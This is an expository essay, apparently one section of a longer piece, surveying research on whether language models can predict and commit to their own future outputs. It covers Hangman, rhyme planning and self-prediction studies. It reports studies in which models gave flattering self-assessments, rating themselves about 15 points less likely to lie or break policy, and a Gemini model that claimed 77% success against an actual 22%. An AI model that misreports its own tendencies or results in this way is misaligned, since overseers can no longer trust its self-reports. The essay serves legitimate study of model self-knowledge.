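In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chat model that says "I've thought of a word" has a particular word in mind. A model can pick a word in its hidden reasoning, but standard chat software discards that reasoning after each turn, so only the visible conversation remains on the next turn.

In one experiment, researchers had models host Hangman and stopped the game after four turns. They then continued it in several separate copies, asking for the secret word in one and asking whether it was a certain word in each of the others. All five candidate words fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed in the first copy and no to the other four. Four models playing without private notes passed in 2% to 12% of games. When the software let them keep a short private note and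 rewrote it each turn, they passed in 76% to 100%.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model without private memory can't answer consistently with a secret while the conversation leaves that secret undetermined. If two possible secrets fit the same conversation, the model must answer identically in both cases, so it can't preserve a choice between them. But a model that always used "jazz" as its secret word would answer consistently without remembering anything, so the proof applies only to models that could have chosen different words.

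In most of these games, then, "I will reveal my word at the end" doesn't refer to a word the model has already chosen. The word it will reveal may already be determined, though. If the model uses greedy decoding with repeatable arithmetic and the player's guesses are fixed, only one word can appear at the end, even though the model hasn't picked it in the ordinary sense.

### Planning a rhyme

Within a single reply, a model can settle on a word before writing it. Researchers have studied this with rhyming couplets. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives an example whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model that improvises looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, while a model that plans picks one earlier and writes the line to lead up to it. According to the paper, Jack Lindsey and colleagues showed that Claude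 3.5 Haiku planned ahead for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates places inside the model where a researcher can read off the coming rhyme from places where the model uses it, because information about the rhyme can be present without being used. To find the second kind, researchers replace the model's internal state at one place with its state from a run leading to a different rhyme. If the line then ends with the other rhyme, the replaced state helped cause the original ending.

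*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) made a similar change to the Qwen-3 models, which altered the final rhyme in those with 8 to 14 billion weights. The words leading up to the rhyme seem to have adapted less. When an unaltered model completed the line from those words, it produced the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The paper concludes that these models represent a later word in advance (forward planning) but don't choose earlier words to suit it (backward planning). *What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, and reports implicit planning in 23 models, the smallest with 1 billion weights.

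A state that represents a later word and helps bring it about is more like an intention than a forecast. A prediction about that word can then be true of something that already exists when the prediction is made. But the word need not be settled yet, since Claude 3.5 Haiku represented two candidate words. A model may also be unable to report such a state.

### Looking Inward

Researchers have also asked models directly about their own behavior. Most later work responds to *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked a model to predict a property of its answer to a prompt, such as the answer's second letter or whether it would favor the short-term or the long-term option. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt in a separate conversation to see what the model did.

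At first the models predicted their own behavior about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them further on up to 30,000 examples of their own behavior. To test whether a model was using anything beyond those examples, they trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behavior. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so greater general ability can't explain the difference.

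In another test, researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They didn't tell GPT-4o about the change. Its predictions about itself matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its answer might work out "Fuji" internally and then extract the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict the main character of a story they would write, or the tone of a film review, since they can't work out a whole story before writing the first word. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

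These predictions are about what the model *would* say if asked, even if it never is. With greedy decoding and repeatable arithmetic, the weights and the prompt determine the answer even if nobody runs the prompt, just as a two-headed coin would land heads if flipped, even if nobody flips it. With sampling, they determine only the probability of each answer. If a model would name a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, the best prediction is that the second letter of its answer has a 70% chance of being "a". Training on single answers reduced Llama's average error in predicting such distributions from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training another model to predict Llama reduced the error only to 21.3.

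### Does a model know itself, or models like it?

A model might predict itself well without any special access to its own workings, because the model making the prediction and the model being predicted are alike. Two models with similar training would then predict each other well too. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

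One study measured which of two words or sentences a model assigned a higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better. If models have access to their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's, but they did not. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike, and being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity.

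This is a serious alternative explanation of Binder and colleagues' result, because Llama and GPT-4o are not nearly identical. But it doesn't refute that result, since Song and colleagues asked about language and didn't train their models to predict themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models do predict themselves better, because they can use the same concepts in predicting as in acting, but that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing.

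Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that a model which simulates itself has privileged access, meaning that it uses information an outsider lacks. They deny that this is introspection in a strong sense, which would require the model to represent its own states *as* its own. They also show that an experiment can easily seem to find privileged access. In some earlier studies, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text predicted the labels just as well, so the models may not have consulted their internal states.

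Newer experiments in *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) had a different result. They tested models without special training, for instance by asking for the fifth word of a reply the model had not yet written. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, the comparison doesn't control for the effect of similarity that Song and colleagues identified.

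Naphade and colleagues also asked models which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length. GPT 5.2's immediate prediction was closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answer was. They conclude that the model has access to its later decisions. But in a different model, they found that asking about its future choice spread its attention over more of the dilemma, which they suggest led to a more careful analysis. If so, the model may be predicting its later choice by thinking harder about the dilemma, as Daniel did when his friend asked about the wedding.

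*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behavior more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models learned to describe their own internal workings better than other models could. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Each improved a lot, but the other model judged those claims equally well when trained on the same data. These results suggest that models have some advantage with short answers and internal states, though nobody appears to have shown that it extends to their behavior in general.

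### Predicting general tendencies

A model's claim that it doesn't give in to pressure covers many occasions, and it is closer to what people want to know about the model than a prediction of the second letter of its next answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such claims on nine sets of behavior, including giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and ran three of them with and without extended reasoning.

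The researchers measured how often a model showed each behavior under different conditions, such as how often it abandoned a correct answer in each of many school and university subjects. They then asked the model to predict those rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean that they rose and fell exactly in line with each other, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
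|---|---|
| The model's own report, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction, after seeing its record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model's prediction, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's prediction, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| The average of what other models predicted about themselves from those questions | 0.35 |
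| The average of how other models behaved | 0.53 |

The models' predictions somewhat reflected how AI systems behave in general, but almost nothing about how the models differed from one another. Asking a model about "you" instead of AI agents in general mainly made its answers more flattering. On harmful behaviors, its estimates for itself were about 15 percentage points lower. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement.

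This fits the example in which no single calculation contains the 0.7. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may be able to predict a property of one answer because it represents that answer while making the prediction. A rate across many situations exists only in the weights as a whole, so the model would have to learn it as a separate fact.

Some models can describe tendencies that researchers trained into them. According to Song and colleagues, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code and found that the models could then say, "The code I write is insecure." According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice in randomly generated proportions. The models reported the proportions accurately, but they may have stored them as facts during training instead of observing their own decisions.

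Training a model on a record of its own behavior can also make the record out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, the models got better at predicting the behavior in the record, but the training changed how they behaved, so a model could accurately describe what it used to do instead of what it does now. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem because, for the predictions to be accurate, the training would have to produce a model that its own training data still describe.

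### Forecasts of success and statements of preference

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about whether it would complete its tasks, although most could predict to some extent which tasks they were more likely to complete. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. The models mostly accepted or declined work sensibly given their own estimates, so their poor decisions came from errors in those estimates.

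A learned system can misjudge its own performance even in hindsight. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model estimated its success rate at 77% after finishing its tasks, but the actual rate was 22%. The model was judging past work, so its error can't come from the future being open.

A model can also correctly predict what it will try to do but be wrong about whether it will succeed. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' stated preferences, expressed as general principles, with their choices in detailed scenarios. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that models in such scenarios don't face the consequences of their choices. It had 20 models perform the tasks they chose, and found that the models had similar preferences over questions and kinds of work.

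The answer options researchers offer can also affect how accurate a model's predictions about itself appear. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer "equal" or "depends" to a dilemma instead of forcing them to pick an action. A forced choice can make a model with no settled preference look as if it had one. The model's earlier statement about what it would choose may then seem false when it was only more definite than it should have been.

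### Accuracy, privileged access and commitment

A prediction can be accurate without privileged access. In Blandfort and Pawar's table, the best predictor of a model's behavior is the average behavior of other models, which can be found without asking the model anything. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, Llama had privileged access but was still right less than half the time.

Neither shows that a model is committed to doing what it predicts. A model that correctly predicts a 30% chance that it will give up on a long task has made a calibrated forecast, meaning that events it assigns a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, but it has not formed an intention to give up. Conversely, a model may be committed to finishing a task if it outputs "I will finish this" and arranges its later steps accordingly, even if it fails as often as Gemini did. The rhyme experiments come closer to testing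 commitment than the self-prediction experiments because they examine whether an earlier state guides what the model does later.

Accuracy scores also can't settle whether predictions of open choices are already true. Researchers score a prediction by comparing it with the eventual output. An Ockhamist will say that the predictions that match were true all along, and Todd will say that they were false, but both will record the same score. If the van's road depends on a physically random draw with a 70% chance of north, no method that uses only the state of the world at 9:00 can have an expected accuracy above 70%. This limit follows from the chances, whether or not the predictions were already true.

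### Telling a forecast from self-fulfilment

A high score may not show that a model's predictions reflect any existing tendency. Suppose a model writes "north" or "south" at random and then does what it wrote, like the conforming courier. Its predictions will always be correct. Another model always predicts north, and would go north 90% of the time whatever it wrote. Its predictions are correct less often, but they reflect a real tendency.

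Binder and colleagues' design rules out self-fulfilling predictions, because the model that acts never sees the prediction. To measure self-fulfilment, researchers could save a model's state and restart it many times, inserting a prediction in some runs and leaving it out in others.

| Imaginary model | Goes north with no statement | After "I will go north" | After "I will go south" |
|---|---|---|---|
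| Forecasts a fixed tendency | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Does whatever it has written | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Has a tendency that its statement affects | 70% | 90% | 40% |

The difference between the last two columns measures how much the statement influences the choice. An inserted sentence may be one the model would never have written, and the model may respond to it strangely. Researchers can avoid this by choosing moments when the model sometimes writes one statement and sometimes the other. The runs are identical until the random draw picks "north" or "south", so the draw works like the random assignment of patients to groups in a medical trial.

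Two further changes would help show whether the model is committed to going north or just continuing a text. Researchers could attribute the same sentence to the dispatcher. If the model follows her prediction as readily as its own, it isn't treating its own statement as a decision. Researchers could also close the north road at 9:30. A model that only made a forecast should lower its estimate, while one that intended to go north should look for a way around the closure, or drop the plan and cancel the unloading bay it booked at the mill.
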